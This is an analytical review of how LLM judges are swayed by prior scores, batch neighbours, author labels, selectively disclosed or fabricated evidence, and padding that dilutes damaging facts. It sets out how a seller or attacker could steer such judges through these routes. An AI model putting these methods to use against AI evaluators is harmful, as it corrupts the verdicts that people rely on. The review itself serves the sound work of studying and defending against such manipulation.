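To find which parts of the model produce the anchoring effect, the researchers ran the control prompt, kept the activity in a chosen set of internal connections, and overwrote everything else with activity from the anchored prompt. If the model still behaved as it did without an anchor, the chosen connections accounted for the effect. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best method for choosing connections between components scored 0.92 to 0.97, while methods that chose whole components scored 0.36 to 0.71.

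Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend on routes through the network, not on a single part that could be removed. Within a model, high and low anchors acted through largely the same routes. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most, so a fix for one version of a model might fail on the next.

The same paper summarises earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, and that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Resistance thus depends more on how strongly a model favours its current answer than on whether that answer is right. Someone trying to sway a judge therefore has a better chance in close cases, and a good accuracy score doesn't show how many of the judge's correct verdicts were reached with low confidence.

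When an assessor is unsure, it makes sense to give more weight to an outside number if that number carries information. A slot machine's number carries none, so it should get no weight, however unsure the assessor is.

### An earlier score for the same work

A score from an earlier round of review is a more realistic anchor for an LLM judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight judges grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also included a statement that the text was a revision, the attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

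| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The two increases in pass rate are within the margin of error. Of the eight models, the two strongest commercial ones showed the largest drops in score, so these results don't support the idea that capability protects a judge. The effect was weakest in code review, with an average change of −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for the other three kinds of task.

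It is less clear whether this is anchoring in the 1974 sense. An anchor should pull harder the further it lies from the judge's own estimate. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when a prior score appeared, but the probabilities of its possible scores were nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, its score did move with the prior score, by about 0.27 points for each point of difference. A warning to disregard the prior score removed this effect but not the overall drop. GPT-4.1 seems to have responded partly to being told that the work had failed before, whatever the prior score was. The design can't confirm this, because the attempt number appeared along with the score and every prior score was a failing one. It also can't show whether a high prior score would raise a verdict.

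Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 real messages from a compliance system, which human reviewers had sorted into compliant, drifting and prohibited. An older Llama-3-8B classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it was shown no earlier label and 11.3% when it was shown the wrong one. The other 219 messages had been labelled correctly, so the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a false label for each. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it adopted the false label in 10.2% of the cases it had judged correctly without one. The warning did help here, as accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 was shown the false label.

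A judge may also read its own earlier answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models grow more confident as they build on their own answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became about 3 percentage points less confident, and the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were under one point and not significant. In conversations between models, the first speaker's opinion can act as the anchor. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) separates that pull from a general tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. Studies of earlier verdicts need to separate the two as well, because a model that tends to agree would endorse a previous verdict even without anchoring.

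### Verdicts on the neighbouring items

To save money, organisations often put many items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. By the time a model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 comments, it has read the other 24 and written 11 verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much this affects the verdicts. They assigned the same 2,000 items to different random batches of 25 for each of three tasks: judging harm in social media comments, grading short answers and rating reviews.

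Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters changed 11–22% of their decisions about harm and grades when they judged the same item in a new batch. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than after trivial edits such as rewording the instruction. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6–15% of their decisions. In one case, Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer correct when it graded the answer alone, partly correct in two batches and correct again in a third, each time with high confidence. On star ratings, an easier task, 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed.

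The problem barely showed in overall accuracy. For the five smaller models, a standard measure of how well scores separate positive from negative cases changed by −0.033 to +0.010 compared with grading items one at a time. Some items' scores rose and others fell, so the averages hardly changed.

Small shifts in score can reverse many decisions because a decision depends on a cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve with the cutoff at the middle, and the other items in a batch account for only 1% of the variation in scores, an item scored in two random batches will get opposite decisions about 4.5% of the time. If the other items account for 10% of the variation, this rises to 14.4%.

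When a model judges several items in one response, a neighbouring item can influence a verdict through its text or through the verdict the model has already given it. Xie and Alanwar tested these two routes separately by intervening partway through a response. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%. The model's own earlier verdicts work much like the prior scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

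Xie and Alanwar also separated the effect of which items share a batch from the effect of their order. Most of the variation between batches came from the order of the neighbouring items and the item's own position. Yet a majority vote over nine orderings of the same batch left 52–60% of the flips in place, partly because reordering doesn't change which items are in the batch. Even a majority vote over 15 different random batches disagreed with single-item grading on 8.4–17.8% of decisions, so batching shifts verdicts in a consistent direction as well as adding noise. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time.

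These batches were random, so the figures don't measure how far someone could shift a verdict by choosing the other entries in the batch. An applicant who can submit several entries to the same batch could try this.

### Who is said to have written it

A label naming the author can also move a verdict, even though it contains no number or earlier judgment. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics. The models made 192,000 assessments, an average of ten per statement for each model. The researchers kept the statements the same but changed what they told the models about the source, which could be another AI model or a person of a given nationality.

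According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice, the models (Grok, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-mini) generally agreed with one another when they did not know who had written a statement, but this consensus broke down when a source was named. Attributing statements to Chinese authors lowered all four models' agreement with the statements, most of all in DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a fall in agreement from 95% to 15% when identical text was attributed to different sources. That figure is better read as an example of how much a label can change a model's assessment than as a typical effect.

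In the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, Spitale concludes that language models should assist reasoning and never act as judges. The experiment more directly supports the smaller step of hiding the author's name from the judge. Hiding it would remove this source of disagreement, but the verdicts could still be wrong, because four models trained on similar text can share the same mistake.

### When deference is rational

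A judge should still weigh earlier verdicts and source labels according to their reliability, which the likelihood ratio measures. Suppose an independent inspector passes 90% of durable pumps and 30% of poor ones. A "passed inspection" label then has a likelihood ratio of 3 (90% divided by 30%), so an assistant that started at even odds should now put the chance that the pump is durable at 75%.

If every maker writes the label into its own listing, the label is equally common on durable and poor pumps. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the assistant should stay at 50%. If half of all makers write the label themselves and the inspector decides which of the other pumps get it, 95% of durable pumps and 65% of poor ones carry it, for a ratio of about 1.5 and a probability of 59%. If all makers of poor pumps forge the label and no one else does, it appears on every poor pump but only 90% of durable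 ones, so it counts slightly against the pump.

A verdict with a reliable source label can still add little if it rests on evidence the assistant already has. An inspector's verdict on a pump is new evidence if the inspector tested the pump. But if the inspector only read the maker's report, which the assistant has also read, counting the verdict separately counts the report twice. An earlier score from the same model on the same text has the same problem.

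By this standard, GPT-4.1's deference in the compliance test is easier to defend than it first appears. Without labels, it classified 215 of 441 messages correctly (48 in one group and 167 in the other), or about 49%. That was no better than the old classifier, which had got 219 right. In ordinary use, about half of the classifier's labels would have been correct, and giving them some weight might have helped. The experiment supplied only wrong labels, as an attacker would, so it measured the harm from deferring to them but not any benefit from deferring to correct ones.

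Recent models respond more to labels presented as informed than to labels described as arbitrary. Jhang also gave models everyday decisions in which the prompt marked one option as the status quo or the default and said that this option had been chosen at random. These labels mostly had small effects, but advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved the stated probabilities by more than 5 percentage points in every model.

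A rational judge should behave this way if the description of the adviser is true. But the evidence of the adviser's independence was a sentence in the prompt, and a dishonest seller can write the same sentence. In Jhang's anchoring test, the "reliable reference source" was always wrong by a factor of 1.5. A judge that gives more weight to sources described as reliable can therefore be misled by a false description.

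How much weight a label deserves depends on who could have written it, which the judge usually can't tell from the text. A marketplace can keep inspection results in a field that only inspectors can edit and tell its assistant so. The same words in the seller's description deserve no weight, and neither does a programmer's unverified note that an earlier scan found nothing or a student's remark that experts agree with the answer.

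## Can a model be misled by evidence that is true but selected?

Suppose a marketplace checks every claim in its listings, so no seller can forge an inspection label. A seller can still choose which true results to show, as the pump maker did. How much this misleads a reader depends on how the reader assumes the seller chose them.

### Three positive trials out of ten

Suppose a drug trial comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the drug works and 0.4 if it doesn't. The seller runs ten independent trials and shows three positive ones to a reader who starts at even odds that the drug works.

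A naive reader treats the three trials as the whole record. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so three multiply them by 1.75³ ≈ 5.36. That gives a probability of 5.36/6.36, or about 84%.

A second reader knows that the seller ran ten trials and shows three positive ones whenever it has at least three. This reader has learned only that three or more trials were positive. The probability of that is 1 minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

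- If the drug works: 1 − (0.000006 + 0.000138 + 0.001447) ≈ 0.998
- If it doesn't: 1 − (0.0060 + 0.0403 + 0.1209) ≈ 0.833

The likelihood ratio is 0.998/0.833 ≈ 1.20, which gives a probability of 1.20/2.20, or about 55%, that the drug works. A seller whose drug doesn't work will still have three positive trials to show 83% of the time, so the reader learns little from seeing them.

Other assumptions about the seller lead to other answers.

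| What the reader assumes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| The seller ran three trials and shows them all | 5.36 | 84% |
| The seller ran either three trials or ten (equally likely) and shows three positives if it can | 1.50 | 60% |
| The seller ran ten trials and shows three positives if it can | 1.20 | 55% |
| The seller ran twenty trials and shows three positives if it can | 1.00 | 50% |
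| The seller ran ten trials and shows every positive one | 0.04 | 4% |

In the last row, showing three positives means hiding seven negatives, each of which would halve the odds. The same three true results can therefore support answers from 4% to 84%, depending on how they were selected, and the reader can't tell which answer is right by checking the results themselves.

### Why silence should count as bad news

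Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a sale in which the seller has several pieces of data about a product. The seller may report each one, conceal it or describe it vaguely, but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can check it or because the law forbids false advertising.

In the drug example, suppose the buyer knows there were ten trials and that the seller could show all of them. A seller with ten positive trials will show all ten. A seller with nine will show nine, because showing fewer would make the drug look worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to every lower number, so a buyer who sees three positives should conclude there were only three. Economists call this unravelling.

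Milgrom's proof starts from the fact that a seller can always report everything. A seller who hides something must therefore expect the buyer's estimate to be at least as high as it would be after a full report. But a rational buyer who understands the seller's strategy makes estimates that are right on average, so if they were too high for some products, they would be too low for others. No seller would accept an estimate that is too low, so hiding data gains the seller nothing. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that whatever the seller withholds is unfavourable, and the seller's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

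This result depends on the buyer being able to detect concealment. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests studying cases where the buyer can't verify how much data the seller has. An AI judge often can't verify this either, since it seldom knows how many trials a company ran. Jiang (2019) notes in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* that a firm has so many measures it could report that the market can never be sure it has seen all the relevant ones. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broader class of disclosure games and finds outcomes in which the informed party reveals only part of what it knows, or nothing.

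Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few observations. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. When a result can only be positive or negative, the rest could still be either after three positives, which leaves the buyer at 55%. A product page with room for three results, or a judge that reads only a short summary, creates the same situation.

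A naive reader may judge better when opposing sides each choose evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a model in which two litigants produce costly evidence for a jury that treats the evidence they select as if it were random. When both sides produce evidence, the jury reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. But most product listings and essays reach a judge with nobody arguing the other side.

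### Steering a judge who sees every result

A seller who must report every result can still choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but can decide how to investigate. The judge knows 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30 defendants in every 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

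The judge has made no mistake in reasoning. The incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 1/(3/7), or 7/3, which moves her odds of guilt from 3 to 7 up to even. On the account given earlier, this is persuasion, not manipulation, because her belief moves exactly as far as the evidence warrants. Yet the investigation doesn't improve her accuracy, since she reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. A vendor could steer a well-calibrated AI judge in the same way by picking a security test that every secure product passes and many insecure ones pass too.

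The prosecutor gains because the verdict changes abruptly at a cutoff. The judge's average belief in guilt stays at 30%, since she assigns 50% to 60 defendants and 0% to the other 40. No choice of test can raise a rational judge's average stated probability, so evaluators can spot a naive judge by checking whether the average is too high. In the drug example, the seller can show three positives in about 92% of cases, and the naive reader answers 84% in each. Even if the reader answered 0% in the rest, the average would be 77%, although only half of the drugs work.

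Selection can also combine with framing. In *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), wording shifts the receiver's starting belief and the evidence then updates it. If framing raised the judge's starting belief from 30% to 40%, the prosecutor could use an investigation that incriminates two-thirds of the innocent, and the judge would convict about 77 defendants in 100. If she started at 25% instead, the original investigation would raise her belief only to 44%, and she would acquit everyone. Dütting and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff generally jumps like this when the framing varies and the test stays fixed. They used language models to simulate human audiences and search for effective wording, so their experiments don't measure how easily a model acting as a judge can be steered.

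### Do models notice what is missing?

No published experiment seems to have put a language model in the position of Milgrom's buyer, facing an interested party that chose what to show. Such a test would be simple to run. A researcher could show a model the three positive trials, vary the description of how the seller chose them, and see whether its answer changes between 84%, 55% and 4%.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) studies a closely related question by having models play both sender and receiver in persuasion games. According to the paper, models don't perfectly match the rational receivers in the theory. As senders, larger models disclosed information more as the theory predicts, so a seller with a capable model may already have help choosing what to reveal.

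A model has to notice that a record is incomplete before it can draw any conclusion from what the record leaves out. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,500 pairs of synthetic questions. Both questions in a pair show the same facts and differ only in whether the source is complete. A typical question asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the titles shown contains it. The right answer is "no" if those titles are the complete index, but "I don't know" if they are only the top 20 search results.

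With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" on 37% (Qwen3.5-9B), 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76% (Gemma-4-12B) of the questions where they should have answered "unknown". The opposite error, answering "unknown" when the record was complete, was less common, at 22%, 12% and 1% respectively.

The models did much better when the text stated how complete the source was. Given an explicit rule and told to reason step by step, all three got both versions right in about 95% or more of such pairs. When only the type of source showed that the list was partial, they got both versions right in 6–15% of pairs with the same prompt. The second case is closer to selected evidence, because a seller who picks three trials out of ten is unlikely to say so.

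Making a model more suspicious prevents some errors but causes others. When Min and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to answer "unknown" by default, its unjustified noes fell from 27% to 13%, but its unjustified unknowns rose from 13% to 31%. Its accuracy barely changed, from 80% to 78%. This was mostly a threshold shift, meaning that the model answered "unknown" more readily but got no better at telling when that answer was justified.

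The problem also appeared with real documents. With the explicit rule and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B recognised that a partial list of conference papers was inconclusive 67% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 28% and Gemma-4-12B 3%. Nobody had chosen these lists to persuade, so the test did not measure whether the models would also suspect, as the buyer must, that the missing items are unfavourable.

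LLM judges can miss omissions even when they have the full record. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note based on it. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79–0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact and 0.50–0.63 when it was a missing one, where chance is 0.5. Fox and colleagues suggest that asking whether anything is missing gives the model no text to check. Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still found well under half of the flawed notes.

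In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models that saw an original document beside an edited copy found most insertions but did far worse on deletions. In a separate study with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors, so the difficulty with noticing omissions may be particular to machine judges.

The remaining evidence is about recognising slanted claims. *RCMN* (2026) finds that models are less reliable at identifying how a public message misleads when the answer depends on information the message omits. In *Cherry-pick Override*, four judges read evidence for and against a claim and sometimes ruled for one side, even though their instructions allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicts. All four made this error both on claims whose evidence was naturally mixed and on claims where the researchers had combined supporting and opposing sources. Retrieving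 more evidence would not fix this error, because the judges had already read both sides.

### True statements about something else

A party can also select by offering a true fact that doesn't answer the question, such as last year's failure rate for a product that has since changed. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such facts mislead models. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions comes with three statements. One gives the right answer. Another gives a true fact about a different time, place or entity, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asks about 2015. The third falsely gives the 2016 figure for 2015, so it supports the same wrong answer as the second. The models could also choose "insufficient information".

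The researchers tested six open-weight models, with the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode turned off. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly when shown no statement, which left between 388 and 512 questions per model. The table gives the percentage of these on which the model switched to the wrong answer. The last two columns average over both orders of presentation and leave out the few questions a model got wrong when it saw only the correct statement.

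| Model | True but out of scope | False | True but out of scope, plus correct statement | False, plus correct statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 63.7 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4 | 70.9 | 0.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.6 | 85.4 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | 77.8 | 0.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.4 | 77.9 | 0.6 | 20.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.8 | 76.7 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| Average | 29.3 | 75.4 | 0.9 | 21.0 |

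Out-of-scope statements misled the models 29.3% of the time, and false ones 75.4%. Excluding OLMo-2-13B lowers the out-of-scope average to 20.6% across the other five models. Adding the correct statement almost eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one, which makes sense because the two don't conflict. A false statement contradicts the correct one, and the models had no way to check which was true.

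Order made a large difference when the statements conflicted. The false statement misled the models 38.1% of the time when it came first and 3.9% when it came second. Both statements followed the question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being closer to the question. For out-of-scope statements, the corresponding rates were 1.4% and 0.5%.

Some models chose the wrong answer even though they could tell that the statement didn't apply. In a separate request, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each statement applied to its question, using a sample of 200. The out-of-scope statements all named the time, place or entity they described, and the models recognised 62.4% of them. Even with the statements they recognised, the models chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions they had originally got right. OLMo-2-13B did so on 62.3%, and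 the other five averaged about 12%. Because the two tasks were separate requests, a model may have noticed the mismatch in one and missed it in the other.

Part of the 29.3% probably reflects lucky guesses. A model that guessed right may reasonably switch when shown the following year's figure, since wages often stay the same from year to year. Wang and colleagues reordered the answer options on the 200-question sample and kept only the questions that a model got right under all three orders. Out-of-scope statements then misled the models about 18% of the time, down from 28%, or 9.5% of the time if OLMo-2-13B is excluded. False statements still misled them 58% of the time.

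These statements are also easier to handle than a selected record because each one includes its scope. A careful judge can reject one from its text alone, whereas nothing in the three drug trials reveals that the other seven exist. Telling the models to use only applicable statements roughly halved the errors, mainly because the models abstained more often.

### Evidence that is false but hard to check

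Milgrom's argument assumes that the seller can't lie. If any seller could freely invent a positive trial, positive results would be no better evidence than an inspection label that every maker writes for itself. A judge can correct for selection by working out how the seller chose which results to show, but to correct for fabrication it must either estimate how often such sources invent results or find someone who can check them.

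Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, measured how models respond to well-made fabrications. Their benchmark, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims that GPT-4.1 derived from real news articles in eight subject areas, at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4.1 also invented supporting evidence for each claim, such as expert statements or leaked reports. It then criticised and rewrote that evidence over several rounds to remove conflicts with well-known facts. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence they reviewed to be credible.

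Seven models, counting Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning as two, then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows the average scores for the hardest claims, which stay close to the original article but change its logic or leave out key context.

| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
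| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Averaged over models and difficulty levels, belief rose by 93%. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's score on the easiest claims rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, but remained below the midpoint of 3, which still indicates disbelief. On the hardest claims, every model moved from below the midpoint to above it, which is clearer evidence of harm. First drafts had little effect and made GPT-5 more sceptical, so revising the drafts mattered more than simply having evidence.

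Qwen2.5-72B ended with higher scores than Qwen2.5-32B, so Wan and colleagues conclude that larger models can be more susceptible. But the larger model also started higher, and its belief rose less at every level of difficulty. The evidence that reasoning increases susceptibility is stronger. Qwen-turbo's final scores were 23% higher with reasoning than without, even though its starting scores were slightly lower. This result comes from only one model, however, and their explanation, that reasoning leads the model to favour a coherent story over stored knowledge, remains a hypothesis.

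On 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, the fabricated evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's, often replacing cautious advice with riskier advice. Warning a model about the apparent purpose of the evidence reduced its belief in the false claims.

A judge can reason well and still become more convinced by this evidence, since human experts also found most of it credible. To detect fabrication, the judge needs an outside record of whether the expert spoke or the report exists. This check finds nothing wrong with evidence that is true but selected, so it is more useful to ask for the complete record. An honest answer would reveal the seven missing trials, but a seller who can fabricate results could respond with seven more invented successes.

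## Does adding harmless material weaken damaging evidence?

A seller who hands over the complete record can still surround a bad result with harmless detail. Suppose one pump design in ten has a faulty seal, and the maker's report mentions a leak that is 20 times more likely with a faulty seal than with a sound one. The report also gives the paint colour, crate size, test-room temperature and trial date, each of which is equally likely whether the seal is faulty or sound.

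The prior odds of a faulty seal are 1 to 9. The leak multiplies them by 20, which gives 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%. The other four details each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at about 69% however many such details the maker adds.

Evidence dilution means adding neutral or weak material so that strong evidence counts for less. It would work against a judge that averages likelihood ratios instead of multiplying them. The geometric mean of one ratio of 20 and four ratios of 1 is the fifth root of 20, or about 1.82. A judge that multiplies its prior odds by that average alone puts the probability of a faulty seal at 17%.

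| Neutral details added | Average likelihood ratio | Averaging judge's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 4.47 | 33% | 69% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 23% | 69% |
| 4 | 1.82 | 17% | 69% |
| 9 | 1.35 | 13% | 69% |

The first harmless detail lowers the averaging judge's estimate the most. A buyer who rejects any pump that is more likely than not to be faulty would accept this one after a single remark about paint. Weak evidence against the pump would help the maker too. If the report mentions a slight vibration with a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of the paint, the correct probability of a fault rises to 82%, but the averaging judge's estimate falls from 69% to 41%.

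Padding, like wording, can itself be evidence. If makers of faulty pumps pad their reports more often than other makers do, a judge who knows this should be more suspicious of a padded report.

### The dilution effect in people

In 1981, the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described a dilution effect, in which people made less extreme predictions about a person when useful information came with useless details. Later researchers questioned whether those details were neutral. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that such details change how well the person seems to fit a category. For example, a detail that seems atypical of engineers weakens predictions based on the person being an engineer, while a typical detail can strengthen them.

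Another explanation is that people usually mention things because they matter, so a listener may reasonably look for meaning in a remark about paint. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to this habit. In its experiment, information about a product influenced people's judgments less when it came with irrelevant information.

Experiments with urns avoid both problems. Participants know what two urns contain and must work out which one a series of balls came from. If white balls are equally common in both, a white ball is neutral by design. The results conflict, according to the review of earlier work in *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026). Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that neutral samples pulled estimates towards 50%. LaBella and Koehler failed to replicate the dilution effect in 2004 when participants revised their estimates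 as each piece of evidence arrived, because the participants largely ignored the neutral items.

Albertazzi and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which suggests that presentation matters. One group read clues about a theft with two suspects, and knew how probable each kind of clue was if one suspect or the other was guilty. Some clues named a suspect. Others were neutral: they described the investigation and were equally probable whoever was guilty. After a neutral clue, participants changed their estimate 76% of the time, and the average change was 14 percentage points. Many went to exactly 50%, even when their previous estimate had strongly favoured one suspect.

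A second group read the same story with a message saying there was no new information in place of each neutral clue. Their average change was 5 points, and they almost never reset to 50%. A third group solved the same problem with coloured balls and fell in between, at 10 points.

A reset is a different error from averaging. In the pump example, averaging pulls the estimate back towards the 10% prior, while a reset takes it to 50%. Either error could help a seller. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to delay a decision could cause resets with true statements, which would pass a fact-check.

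### Averaging, searching and interference

A language model's estimate could drop after padding for at least three reasons. The model may find the leak but average it with everything else. It may fail to find the leak in a long report. Or irrelevant text may interfere with its computation, even in a prompt too short to hide the leak.

An evaluator can partly distinguish these three explanations. A model that can't name the leak when asked for the worst result in the report has probably failed to find it, and pointing it out should help. Pointing it out would not correct averaging. Interference should appear even when the addition is a single sentence and the question is simple. Most experiments on models concern searching and interference, so averaging is the least tested of the three.

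In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested how well models find harmful sentences in long text. They mixed toxic comments, offensive language or hate speech into numbered lists of harmless sentences and asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B for the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 5–50% of the sentences were harmful.

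The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew longer. They generally did better when the harmful sentences came at the beginning and when the abuse was explicit rather than implied. Performance was best when about a quarter of the material was harmful, and it fell when harmful sentences were very sparse, as they would be if an author padded the material with harmless text.

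Part of this decline may come from a higher threshold for flagging a comment. When Llama-3-8B judged comments from one dataset one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones, but it flagged 37% of all comments although only 11% were toxic. When it judged them in a list, the share it flagged was closer to 11%. A higher threshold would make it miss more toxic comments but also flag fewer harmless ones. That may be an improvement for a moderation service, but someone who writes a harmful comment still benefits.

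Padding can also hurt when it contains nothing relevant. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, added sentences describing beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They put 10 or 30 of these sentences before each question and the same number after it, or placed two between every sentence of the question. They also removed the line breaks so the layout wouldn't show where the question began.

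The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini generally fell, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin expect filler that resembles the subject to do more harm, because scenery is easy to recognise as irrelevant. They call the experiment a small demonstration, and it can't show whether the models lost track of the question or suffered interference while answering it.

### How an irrelevant sentence interferes

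Interference is easier to see in a task where the model has almost nothing to search. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examine how a model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting the unrelated sentence "Computers are useful" in front of it lowers the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. The scores are logarithmic, so if the scores of all other words stayed the same, the first sentence would divide the odds of "Berlin" by about 3 and the second by about 10.

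The researchers studied five small models without chat training: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. They looked at attention heads, components that gather information from earlier words to help predict the next one. Some heads gave less support to the right answer when they also attended to the irrelevant text. The researchers split the output of each of these heads into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else.

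The irrelevant text pushed the prediction towards words related to computers, but it barely reduced support for "Berlin" directly. That support fell mainly because the attention heads took less information from the question, even though the information the model associates with Germany was still there. When the researchers stopped about ten heads from attending to the added text, four of the models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost to distraction on maths and question-answering tasks, which supports this explanation.

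An attention head's weights add up to one, so attention to an irrelevant sentence leaves less for the question. Similarly, the averaging judge gives the leak less weight with each extra detail. The comparison is loose, because recalling a capital city is different from weighing evidence, and the study didn't test large models or adversarial text.

Added text can also have an emotional tone. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short, morally irrelevant stories before moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. Some of the questions offered a clear choice, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

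On these clear choices, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average, but every other kind of story lowered it too. When the baseline was a neutral story instead of no story, the largest average drop in any of the four models was only a little over 10 points. So most of the effect on Llama-3.2-3B came from having a story at all, and a smaller part came from the story's tone.

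Tone mattered more when the models judged other people. Qwen3-4B was over 20 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant story than after no story, and over 15 points more likely than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1's judgments of other people did not change significantly, although unpleasant stories made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral action in the clear cases. A bias towards disapproval is closer to framing than to dilution, because the tone of the added text pushes the verdict in a particular direction.

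### Why some judges appear immune

Two other studies found that irrelevant material had little or no effect. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. At each later check, the model saw its previous assessment and new evidence. In 4,545 of these updates, neutral evidence left the estimated risk unchanged. Restating the previous measurements changed it by an average of 0.74 percentage points and left it exactly the same 97% of the time.

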